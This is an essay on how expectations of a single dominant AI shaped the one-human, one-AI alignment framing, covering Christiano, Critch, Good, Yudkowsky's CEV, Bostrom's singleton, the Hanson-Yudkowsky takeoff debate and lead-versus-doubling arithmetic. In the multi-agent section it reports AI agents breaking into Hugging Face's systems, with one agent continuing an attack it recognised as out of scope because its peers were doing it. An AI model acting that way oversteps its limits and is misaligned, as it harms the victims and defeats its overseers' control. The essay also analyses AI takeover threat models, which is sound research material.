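# How the expectation of a single dominant AI shaped the one-human, one-AI problem of alignment

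## What the one-human, one-AI framing says and how its origin can be tested

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Much of the technical work concerns one AI system and the one person it should serve. According to a common account of the field's history, this focus came from an early expectation that a single AI would surpass all others and come to control the world.

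Suppose Ana has a software assistant that does her shopping. It should buy what she wants and check with her when a purchase matters enough to justify the interruption. Ana is the assistant's *principal*, a term from economics for the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined alignment for such a pair: an AI A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants. The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. If Ana prefers oranges but the assistant buys apples because it wrongly believes she likes them, it is still aligned with her in Christiano's sense. The definition also leaves out the problem of working out which course of action is right. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called the property *intent alignment*, and the name is still used.

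Now Ana's flatmate Ben starts to use the same assistant. Ben wants different things, so "what H wants" no longer has a single meaning. The assistant could give each flatmate's preferences a fixed weight and maximize the weighted sum. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this approach, since it shows that many reasonable ways of combining preferences are equivalent to such a sum. But Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in an interview with Filan (2020) that the theorem assumes everyone holds the same beliefs. Critch and two co-authors had worked out what happens without that assumption.

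Suppose the flatmates have 100 euros left for the weekend, and each cares only about how much is spent on their own wishes. Ana thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. The assistant could split the money evenly, or it could promise all of it to Ana if it rains and all of it to Ben if it stays dry. Under the second plan each expects 80 euros on average, so both prefer it to a sure 50. More generally, suppose person *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ and gave probability *P*ᵢ(*o*) to the events *o* that the assistant then observes. The assistant must from then on give person *i* a weight proportional to *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*o*), or some other plan would be better for one person and no worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. With equal starting weights, rain moves the balance to 0.4 against 0.1, or four to one in Ana's favour. The assistant has in effect arranged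 a bet between its two users, and whoever predicts better gains control over it. This problem cannot arise in a theory of one assistant and one user. Critch did not recommend such a bet. He told Filan that he expected bad outcomes from it, and that the theorem describes what follows if one cares only about getting both parties to sign up.

A different problem arises when Ben gets his own assistant and each assistant faithfully tries to do what its user wants. Both users want the last ticket to the same concert, so the assistants bid against each other until the winner has badly overpaid, even though each assistant was aligned with its user. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not usually compose, so systems that are aligned individually can be harmful collectively.

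Several assistants may also work for one principal. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents producing a financial report that none of them could write alone. One agent divides up the work, another finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures and another runs the analysis. Bad conduct can also spread through a group. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway. Großmann quotes its reason from an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems: "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent failed as an individual, because it had recognized that nobody intended the attack, but its peers' example was part of why it continued.

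Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, named the four combinations, putting the number of humans first. Ana and her assistant are a *single/single* case. One person with several AI systems is *single/multi*, several people who share one system are *multi/single*, and several people with several systems are *multi/multi*. The "single/single framing" is the alignment problem stated for one AI system that serves one principal.

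### Two assumptions in one phrase

The framing sets both the number of humans and the number of AIs at one, and a researcher can have a reason for one choice without having a reason for the other. A researcher who expects a single AI might want it to serve everybody, which is a multi/single problem. Another might expect millions of AIs and still study each with its own user.

Both "one human" and "one AI" can refer to groups. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is so well organized that an AI system could treat it as one person, though they leave open when that condition holds. A company or a government can therefore be "one human". The term can also expand unnoticed to cover all of humanity. In his AXRP interview, Christiano began with an AI that does what "you" want, moved within a few sentences to what "we" want, and gave as his example of misalignment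 an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity. This shift is harmless in ordinary speech, but it hides the step at which somebody has to say how the wishes of many people become the wishes of one principal. Critch and Krueger also note that a set of interacting AI systems can sometimes equally well be viewed as one composite system.

A problem statement can also describe one AI without assuming that only one exists, just as an engineer can test one bridge without believing it is the only bridge. The historical question is whether alignment researchers described one AI because they expected only one to matter.

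### The claim that a fast takeoff produced the framing

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or less, a slow one lasts decades, and a moderate one lies between. If takeoff is fast, a project that is a few months ahead may complete it before its nearest rival begins. The project could then hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

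Such a holder might set up a *singleton*, a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thought a singleton was a plausible result when one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, because that agency could stop the others from catching up. An outcome is *unipolar* if one agency holds decisive power after advanced AI arrives, and *multipolar* if several do.

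The causal claim is that early researchers posed alignment as a problem between one AI and one principal because they expected a fast takeoff. On this account, they inferred that the first system through the takeoff would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so its aims would determine the future and those of other AIs would hardly matter. They concluded that only that one system needed aligning.

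The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from a single dominant AI to a single principal. An AI that controls the world affects everyone in it, which seems like a reason to give it many principals. A defender of the claim can reply that a single laboratory would build the AI and would first have to make it follow the laboratory's wishes. That reply leads to one principal, but it needs a premise about who builds the AI and who controls it, and that premise doesn't follow from the speed of takeoff.

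Bostrom's concept of a singleton is also broader than the claim needs, since it includes a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies. A person can expect a singleton for that reason without expecting a fast takeoff or a dominant AI.

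Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a recent version of the one-AI half of the claim. They write that research on safety and alignment has mostly dealt with individual systems, "resting on the assumption" that a monolithic artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually emerge, meaning one system that can do any task people routinely do. "Resting on" could mean that the methods suffice only if AGI arrives as one system, which they argue at length. It could also mean that researchers chose the methods because they expected one system. Their main evidence for this historical reading is a list of methods that work on one model at a time, such as training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning. Every explanation of the framing predicts such a list, so the list doesn't favor the historical reading over the others.

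It is easier to show that the expectation was common in arguments about risk. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports Garfinkel's worry that the classic scenarios often involve massive jumps in the capabilities of a single system. The influence may also have run the other way, with the framing shaping what people believed about a dominant AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 interview, Critch called some people who think about alignment "super biased by the single principal, single agent framing". He thought this was why they found it feasible to align an AI that transforms the world and that nobody can stop.

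### Rival explanations

Researchers may have started with one human and one AI simply because that case is the easiest to write down. Critch and Krueger suggest this when they call the focus on single/single work "perhaps conceptually simpler", and they add that getting an AI to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. This is a conjecture about other people's motives, but the pattern is easy to find in formal work. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one AGI that decides whether to confront a "unified human authority". The paper also considers several AGIs and rival human factions, but only at the end. There it conjectures that one AGI's attempt at takeover could draw the others into conflict, and it leaves the formal treatment to future work.

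The framing may also be inherited from reinforcement learning and the economics of employment. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, one agent acts in an environment and learns to maximize a single numerical reward. If a person takes the place of the reward signal, the result is the single/single case. In the economics of employment, an employer hires a worker whose aims may differ from the employer's and whose effort is hard to observe. The *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), likewise pairs one human with one robot, which tries to maximize the human's reward without knowing at first what that reward is. When Filan asked why nobody had proved the theorem about principals with different beliefs before 2017, Critch guessed that the people who studied decisions over time and the people who studied disagreement had never combined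 their subjects, which fits the idea of inheritance. However, both fields also have models with many agents, and economics has models of a worker with several employers, so inheritance alone does not explain why alignment researchers adopted the smallest version.

Commercial products offer a more mundane explanation for the one-human, one-AI framing. A chat assistant answers one user at a time, and its developer trains it to please that user. This could explain much of why the framing persists, but it can hardly explain the framing's origin if the framing is older than the products. The picture of an assistant serving one user is also only roughly accurate. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined OpenAI summarizing customer emails for Microsoft. The customers, Microsoft and OpenAI would each have a stake in what the system does, even though each email has one sender.

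The remaining explanation is that single/single alignment is a necessary first step, however many AIs there will be. Nobody can build a good society out of AI systems without being able to make one system try to do what one person wants. This explanation differs from the appeal to simplicity, because a simple case may teach nothing about the larger one. It also leaves open whether the first step is enough. Critch and Krueger doubt that it is because of their *multiplicity thesis*, which holds that one powerful AI serving one stakeholder will soon be followed by more stakeholders, more systems or both.

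### Evidence that would tell them apart

These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may explain the one-AI assumption and the one-principal assumption. But they lead to different expectations about the reasons authors gave, the order of events, and what researchers did once they no longer believed in a fast takeoff.

| Explanation | Reasons that authors would give | Order of events | After giving up a fast takeoff |
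|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | Only the first system's aims will matter | The forecast comes before the framing, among the same people | Researchers move to problems with many AIs |
| Simplest case | Convenience, with larger cases left for later | The framing appears wherever people write formal models, whatever they forecast | No change until the small case is solved |
| Inheritance | Often none, because the model is standard | The parent fields use the same shape earlier | No change |
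| One user per product | The needs of users and customers | The framing spreads along with commercial assistants | No change while the products keep their form |
| Necessary first step | Methods that fail for one person will fail for many | No fixed order | No change, with an argument for keeping the framing |

Authors' stated reasons are the strongest evidence when they were written down at the time. Critch and Krueger in 2020 and Tomašev and colleagues in 2025 were looking back, and both wanted to move research towards many agents. An author who doesn't mention an expectation may still hold it, and may leave it out because all the intended readers share it. "For simplicity" is such a common phrase in technical papers that authors may use it even when they have other motives.

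The order of events can more easily refute than confirm the claim that expecting a single dominant AI led to the one-human, one-AI framing. If the people who most expected a dominant AI wanted it to serve all of humanity, their expectation did not by itself produce the one-principal assumption. Even if the framing came after the forecast, it may have had another cause.

Changes of mind come closest to an experiment, because they can show whether researchers who stop expecting a single dominant AI also drop the one-human, one-AI framing. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar comparison about urgency in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He was "honestly puzzled" that so many experts on AI risk rejected the extreme scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger from AI, yet still thought the work urgent. He asked why early work on control is especially valuable if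 progress in AI does not come in unusually large lumps. The framing can be tested the same way, by checking whether researchers who expected gradual progress and many AIs went on studying one AI with one user.

If they did, the framing can survive without the expectation, though the expectation may still have given rise to it. Teaching can help keep a convention in use after the reason for it has gone. The AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA uses "alignment" to mean single/single alignment and describes the other combinations "for sake of completeness". Students who learn the word there pick up the framing whether or not they have any view about takeoff.

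## 1965–2008: one superintelligence acting for all of humanity

### Good's intelligence explosion

Most later forecasts of a dominant AI build on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument runs as follows:

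1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine does it better than any person.
2. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer should manage a better machine.
3. The better machine can repeat the step. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people never need to invent anything else.

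Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

The word "first" appears only at the end, and it refers to the history of human invention. Good did not claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would defeat a second one built by somebody else. His summary of the paper describes "ultra-intelligent machines", in the plural, designing all the later ones. A forecast of one dominant system also requires that the explosion finish before a rival project begins its own, that the improvements stay with the machine that made them, and that greater intelligence bring control over the world.

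The repetition in the third step can also fail. If a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and the improvements after that are 5%, 2.5%, and so on, the series levels off about 21% above the starting point. The philosopher David Chalmers kept the assumption that improvement doesn't level off when he restated the argument in *The Singularity*. In his version, each generation of machines creates more intelligent ones, which again leaves open how many machines a generation contains.

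Good did describe a single machine that keeps improving, rather than a chain of ever better machines, when he answered the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He replied that it could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good had already given that answer three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he wanted the world to end up with a single machine of this kind, which he called an oracle, because several might come into conflict, and he wanted the United Nations to control it. He didn't think the first machine would shut out the rest. He imagined that America and Russia might build the first two, and that the machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite link, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this "a possible route to world government". He also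 thought that machines that communicated closely enough would act as one anyway, and that whether there was one machine or several would be "a matter of definition".

Good therefore started with several machines and recommended one, whereas the common account of the field's history goes from one machine to several. His reason was to keep peace between the machines, and the body in charge was to represent the whole world. Other early writers also discussed several machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger from AI, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. None of these texts proposes that a machine should follow the wishes of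 a single owner.

### From Friendly AI to the wishes of humankind

Good's condition about docility became a research subject in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". The question in the abstract is whether creating "this mind" will benefit "the world", so the problem already involved a single AI, with everybody as the beneficiary. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), likewise defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity".

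Under the 2001 design, the programmers tell the AI its ultimate goals, and the AI treats their statements as evidence about the right goals, so it can revise a goal if the programmers discover that they described it badly. Yudkowsky also wanted the result not to depend on who the programmers were. His announcement of the work, headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, lists "programmer-independence" among its topics. The programmers have a special position because they are the nearest source of information, but their wishes are not supposed to count for more than other people's.

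In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) then proposed what such an AI should aim at. He began with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky called his *volition* is for box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. For harder questions, an AI would need a model of Fred's mind and a procedure for working out what he would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky called such a procedure a *dynamic*.

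Fred is only there to explain the concept, although his example looks like single/single alignment. The AI is supposed to extrapolate what all of humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It then acts on the extrapolated wishes that agree, which make up humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV.

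Three quantities describe how far the AI can trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when the answer is unpredictable. *Muddle* is high when a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would be unhappy with a banana and equally unhappy without one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. Agreement between people differs from a majority vote, since a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

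Yudkowsky thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop in a way everyone could see.

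The proposal would also, in principle, remove the reason for the bet between the flatmates Ana and Ben. Their assistant could arrange the bet because it kept their different forecasts of rain. An AI that worked out what each of them would want if they knew more would replace both forecasts with better ones. Yudkowsky similarly expected much disagreement about values to shrink, because some of it rests on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. But he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and he ruled out forcing an answer in that case.

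CEV was meant only as a starting point. It would first work out what procedure humanity would prefer, which might be a constitution, a different AI, or no AI at all. Yudkowsky changed his mind on this point while writing. He had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one, and two days later he moved his rules about agreement out of the core proposal, because rules that require compromise are hard to replace. He added in a June 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list that the collective volition would be the function that makes decisions about the AI's own code, rather than something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. Humanity is therefore only loosely the AI's principal, since nobody gives the AI orders.

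### Why everybody, and why one system

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for including everybody. The programmers, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". If they wrote their own moral principles into the AI, humanity might be stuck with their mistakes forever. A project that favoured its own side would also give everyone else a reason to fight over it.

Yudkowsky developed the last point by imagining that al-Qaeda had competent programmers who were afraid of getting the future wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. "Follow the Qur'an" is useless because the American would never take it. Only advice that both sides could accept is worth giving, and Yudkowsky thought it would be to extrapolate beyond one's present beliefs and to include the whole world. The argument relies on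 each side being cautious and willing to reason this way. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether two such projects would still find something to fight over.

He never argued outright that a single system should carry out CEV, but two passages show why he assumed it. In one, he hopes that his project will set a superintelligence in motion "before anyone else throws something together" that only improves itself. A careless project could wipe out the human species, so there is a race, and the first superintelligence determines the outcome. In the other, he explains why the AI should not just grant each person their own extrapolated wishes. Someone would have to decide how all those wishes interact, and any mistake in the rules would last forever, because individual volitions could not rewrite the rules between them. He called the choice "a one-way hatch" because a collective procedure can later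 choose an individual one, but not the other way round.

A questioner with libertarian views objected that a majority could then coerce a minority. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen. In one of his examples, the extrapolated wishes of 80% of humanity lead to the disenfranchisement of the other 20%. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he regarded that as the programmers taking over the world. At most, he thought, they could appoint a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off.

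During this period, the leading writer on the danger from AI expected one system to determine the future, but the principal he gave it was humanity as a whole, not a single person. Expecting a dominant system even gave him reasons to reject a single principal. He worried that programmers would hijack humanity's future and that rivals would fight over the AI's instructions. These worries are serious because one system would decide so much, and they would matter far less for a shopping assistant. This is strong evidence against the claim that expecting a dominant AI was enough to produce the one-principal assumption, because the person whose forecast the claim relies on wrote down his reasons at the time.

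CEV also counts a little against the view that single/single alignment is a necessary first step. Yudkowsky thought that some wishes shared by a whole population might be much easier to predict than any individual's, just as a pollster can forecast an election without knowing how one voter will decide. However, CEV is defined through models of individual minds, which suggests that an AI would have to understand individuals before it could understand humanity.

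Yudkowsky's ranking of the problems, however, made it easy to postpone the question of whom the AI should serve. He divided the work into keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a goal framework that doesn't wipe out humanity. He rated the last as the hardest. An AI built to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, whether its designers had meant to serve one person or six billion. He also discouraged people from discussing the content of humanity's volition. Anyone who wanted to argue on the SL4 list about what CEV would produce first had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. A researcher who accepted his priorities could work for years on how to give an AI any goal safely without deciding how to combine many people's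 wishes.

### Bostrom's singleton

An AI that carried out CEV would be one kind of singleton. Bostrom defines a singleton as having a highest decision-making agency that can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. That agency could be a friendly superintelligence, a dictatorship, an uploaded human mind that had taken over the world, or a world government. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

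Bostrom claimed that a singleton would bring benefits by solving coordination problems. It could prevent arms races that none of the independent powers want, races to colonize space that burn up its resources, and competition that favours ways of life nobody values. But if the singleton went bad, the whole civilization would too, and no independent power would be left to correct it. The ability to suppress every threat, which protects a good singleton, would also keep a bad one in place.

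Bostrom argued for a singleton, as Good had for a single oracle, to avoid conflict between independent powers. Bostrom's argument does not settle whom the singleton serves, because the definition covers both a dictatorship, which in practice has one principal, and a world republic, which has billions.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

Yudkowsky had largely assumed that one project would outpace the rest of the world, and neither Good nor Bostrom had shown that it would. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the assumption on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether growth after advanced AI arrived would be local, with one system improving itself until it overpowered everyone, or spread across the economy.

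Hanson opened with *Fund UberTool?*, a story about a company that tells investors it has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. The company plans to improve them in secret and then suddenly take over much of the world economy. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. Most companies buy nearly everything they use, because outsiders make it better and more cheaply, and other firms soon copy their good ideas. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build computer tools that would help it build still better tools. The tools were excellent, but they spread to the rest of the industry, and the laboratory did not come to dominate it.

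Hanson's historical evidence came from growth rates. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size could shorten the doubling time to weeks. But each jump had given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the one before. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, farmers displaced many hunters, and countries that industrialized late still gained a great deal. Hanson attributed this to knowledge becoming easier to leak and trade. He therefore forecast extremely fast change with no single winner, a combination that the common account of the framing tends to overlook.

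Yudkowsky replied that economic growth rates describe what human brains have done, and that an AI would change the brain itself. He preferred examples from earlier in the history of life. In *The First World Takeover*, he pointed to the first molecule that could copy itself. Its descendants covered the planet, which an observer could not have predicted from the billions of years before it. Another example was the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's in most respects, yet only humans built cities and rockets.

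Evolution built human brains and brains built science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain. An AI that improves its own thinking uses each gain to find the next, a mechanism Yudkowsky called *recursion*. He expected such a loop either to die out or to accelerate out of control, and thought it unlikely to settle at a pace that humans could follow. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died down when each neutron produced slightly less than one replacement on average, but doubled about every two minutes when that average reached 1.0006.

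A toy model illustrates the two men's disagreement, though neither based his case on it. Let a project's ability be *y*, and suppose it grows at the rate *y*², so that a more able project also improves faster. One project starts at 1.1 and another at 1. When the leader's ability becomes infinite, the follower has reached only 11. If growth is proportional to *y* instead, the leader stays 10% ahead forever. If every improvement leaks immediately, so that both projects always gain the same amount, the leader's advantage stays at 0.1 and soon hardly matters as both totals grow. A dominant AI thus needs both strong recursion and little leakage.

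Hanson expected advances to leak between AI projects because he thought intelligence consists mostly of a large stock of knowledge, much of which projects could buy, sell or copy, as firms do with other software. Yudkowsky expected less leakage because he thought a few deep insights about the design of a mind could matter much more than accumulated knowledge, and that AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements. In his view, a project with those insights could keep them inside one AI and buy or seize more hardware to run it on.

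Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle the matter by comparing analogies, because they disagreed about which past events were relevant. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on ordinary innovations. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky answered that when no past case is close enough, one has to reason about causes and accept rough, qualitative conclusions. Hanson's demand for tested concepts was reasonable, but it favours predictions that familiar patterns will continue, and Yudkowsky was claiming that the pattern would break. Yudkowsky's examples also have a weakness. The first replicator and the first humans had no rivals who could read about their success and copy it, whereas AI laboratories do. Five years later, Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a paper with a section on local and distributed intelligence explosions. He opened the paper by quoting Good's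 argument, which shows how directly he saw himself as continuing it.

The disagreement led Yudkowsky and Hanson to favor different research. If one system will overpower everybody, its goals are the most important thing to get right, so Yudkowsky wanted people to study how an AI can keep a chosen goal while it rewrites itself. Hanson expected growth to be spread across many firms and AIs, so that nobody's goals alone would decide the outcome. He thought it more useful to study how quickly innovations spread, how unequal the gains would be, and whether contracts and property would survive such rapid change. His agenda was multi/multi, one of the four combinations that Critch and Krueger named twelve years later.

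Hanson made the point about law most plainly a year after the debate, in a blog post called *Prefer Law to Values*. People already get along with strangers whose values they don't share, because law protects their property and lets them trade. He thought a future with many kinds of AI would likewise need law that everyone could accept, and that this mattered more than whether the AIs had the right values. He also disliked the idea of building one agent to run the world, however kind its designers.

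Yudkowsky replied that law restrains parties who need each other or who can be outvoted or outfought. A superintelligence that could take what it wanted would have no reason to respect human property unless it already cared about humans, so its values would still matter. An economy of many AIs without human values might keep every contract and still contain nothing that people would recognize as worthwhile. To the charge that he planned to take over the world, he answered in *Not Taking Over the World* that someone who has such power cannot avoid deciding what to do with it. He had conceded the same about CEV in 2004, writing that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

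The reply is strong if one AI can overpower all the others, but whether one could was the point in dispute. Among many AIs of similar strength, each may have a reason to uphold the law that protects it from the rest. Hanson's argument still has a gap, because AIs could respect one another's property and agree to ignore that of humans, as colonial powers signed treaties with each other over land that belonged to neither.

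## 2013–2014: how a lead in AI was expected to become control of the world

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky ended without agreement on whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Bostrom made a detailed case that it could in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarized the question of its fifth chapter as whether a single project will get to "dictate the future". Bostrom's case runs through chapters 4 to 6 and has four premises:

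1. Once an AI reaches roughly human level, it will probably become superintelligent within years at most, and perhaps within days.
2. The leading project will be some months or years ahead of the next one.
3. During a quick takeoff, a gap of that size can grow into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A superintelligence with such an advantage will probably use it to form a singleton.

### How fast an AI could improve

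Bostrom's argument about speed starts from an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's notes on chapter 4, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and does twice as much when it is twice as intelligent. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

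Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. First, an AI near human level would attract money and researchers. Then it would reach what he called the *crossover*, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do. He also thought recalcitrance could be low, because a project might buy more hardware, the AI might quickly read everything on the internet, or one last insight might complete a design that was otherwise ready. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one remained possible.

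Grace reconstructed this argument in ten steps and did not think it held. She singled out the step from heavy investment around human level to either explosive growth or an early crossover. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. This saves 0.05% of Google's work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to help with nearly everything its makers do before this kind of feedback matters much. Grace also checked whether extra money speeds up a technology. She looked at renewable energy, which she chose before she knew the result. Funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, but she found surprisingly little relation between funding and progress.

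A reader in the same discussion questioned whether an AI would gain much by reading the internet, asking why it would not have read most of it already on the way to human level. The same objection applies to spare hardware, since developers have good reason to use cheap resources as soon as they help. Another participant replied that an AI below some threshold might be unable to read at all, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining.

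In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the 2008 dispute so that evidence could settle it. He asked how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself, and described three possibilities.

Yudkowsky called the first case an intelligence *fizzle*, in which each further gain in performance takes exponentially more effort. An AI that does *w* units of work gains only log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain raises the total to log(*w* + log(*w*)). With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908 before reinvestment and 6.915 after it, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the second case, *combustion*, AIs gradually speed up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In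 the third, the *explosion*, an AI gets such large returns from improving its own software and acquiring more hardware that its growth far outpaces human growth.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third case came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had apparently not become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also based on natural selection acting on genes, and engineers may face different obstacles.

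He also used the Chicago reactor to show how much the speed of growth depends on timing. A small share of its neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died out. With them, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached that average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same average can therefore produce growth at speeds that differ more than a thousandfold, depending on how long each round takes. An AI that rewrites its own code can build on each improvement at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them.

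High returns do not by themselves produce a single winner. If improvements spread easily, a population of AIs could go through an intelligence explosion together. Yudkowsky asked his question about both one self-improving AI and "a global population of AIs" that improve themselves, and he chose the word "agency" over "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

### What a lead is worth

Bostrom estimated how far ahead the first project would be by looking at earlier technology races, including those to build nuclear bombs and explore space. In his examples the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead. A rival several months behind would have no chance of catching up during a takeoff of days, but would have years to watch and copy the leader during a takeoff of decades. The outcome of a takeoff lasting months or years is harder to judge, because both projects may be going through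 it at once.

Some arithmetic helps with that case. Let each project double its capability every *d* months, and let the follower be *L* months behind. After *t* months the leader has completed *t*/*d* doublings and the follower (*t* − *L*)/*d*. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

2^(*L*/*d*)

so the only thing that matters is how many doublings fit into the lead.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
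|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 2 | about 20 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 8 | about 8,000 |
| 1 year | 2 | about 4,000 | about 4.5 quadrillion |

A lead of three months is barely noticeable if capability doubles once a year, but overwhelming if it doubles every week. The last figure in the table is absurd, since hardly anything doubles 52 times in a row without reaching a limit. When the leader reaches a limit, the follower reaches the same limit *L* months later. The leader has those *L* months in which to act, and its advantage is permanent only if it uses them to stop the follower.

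The doubling time may also shrink, as Bostrom expected it to after the crossover. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The first three doublings take 21 months, and all the rest fit into the next three. For most of the first year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. But when the leader hits whatever limit finally stops it, the follower has completed only three doublings and reached eight times its starting ability. Bostrom could therefore argue that the first project may end up with a decisive advantage even if the second starts its takeoff before the first has finished.

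In a dissent he contributed to Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, so if productivity rises in step with capability, a team three months ahead would have to double its capability about every 7 days, and a team two years ahead about every 55 days. Even with a lead near the top of Bostrom's range of historical gaps, a small project would have to improve extremely quickly to win by growth alone.

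A project that starts out larger needs fewer doublings to outproduce everyone else, and one that fights may not need to outproduce everyone. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. If change comes 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead should be enough to dominate the world, and if it comes 100 times as fast, 0.3 years should be enough, because each is equivalent to a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. However, no country led all the others by that much at the time. Several were near the front, and they kept one another in check.

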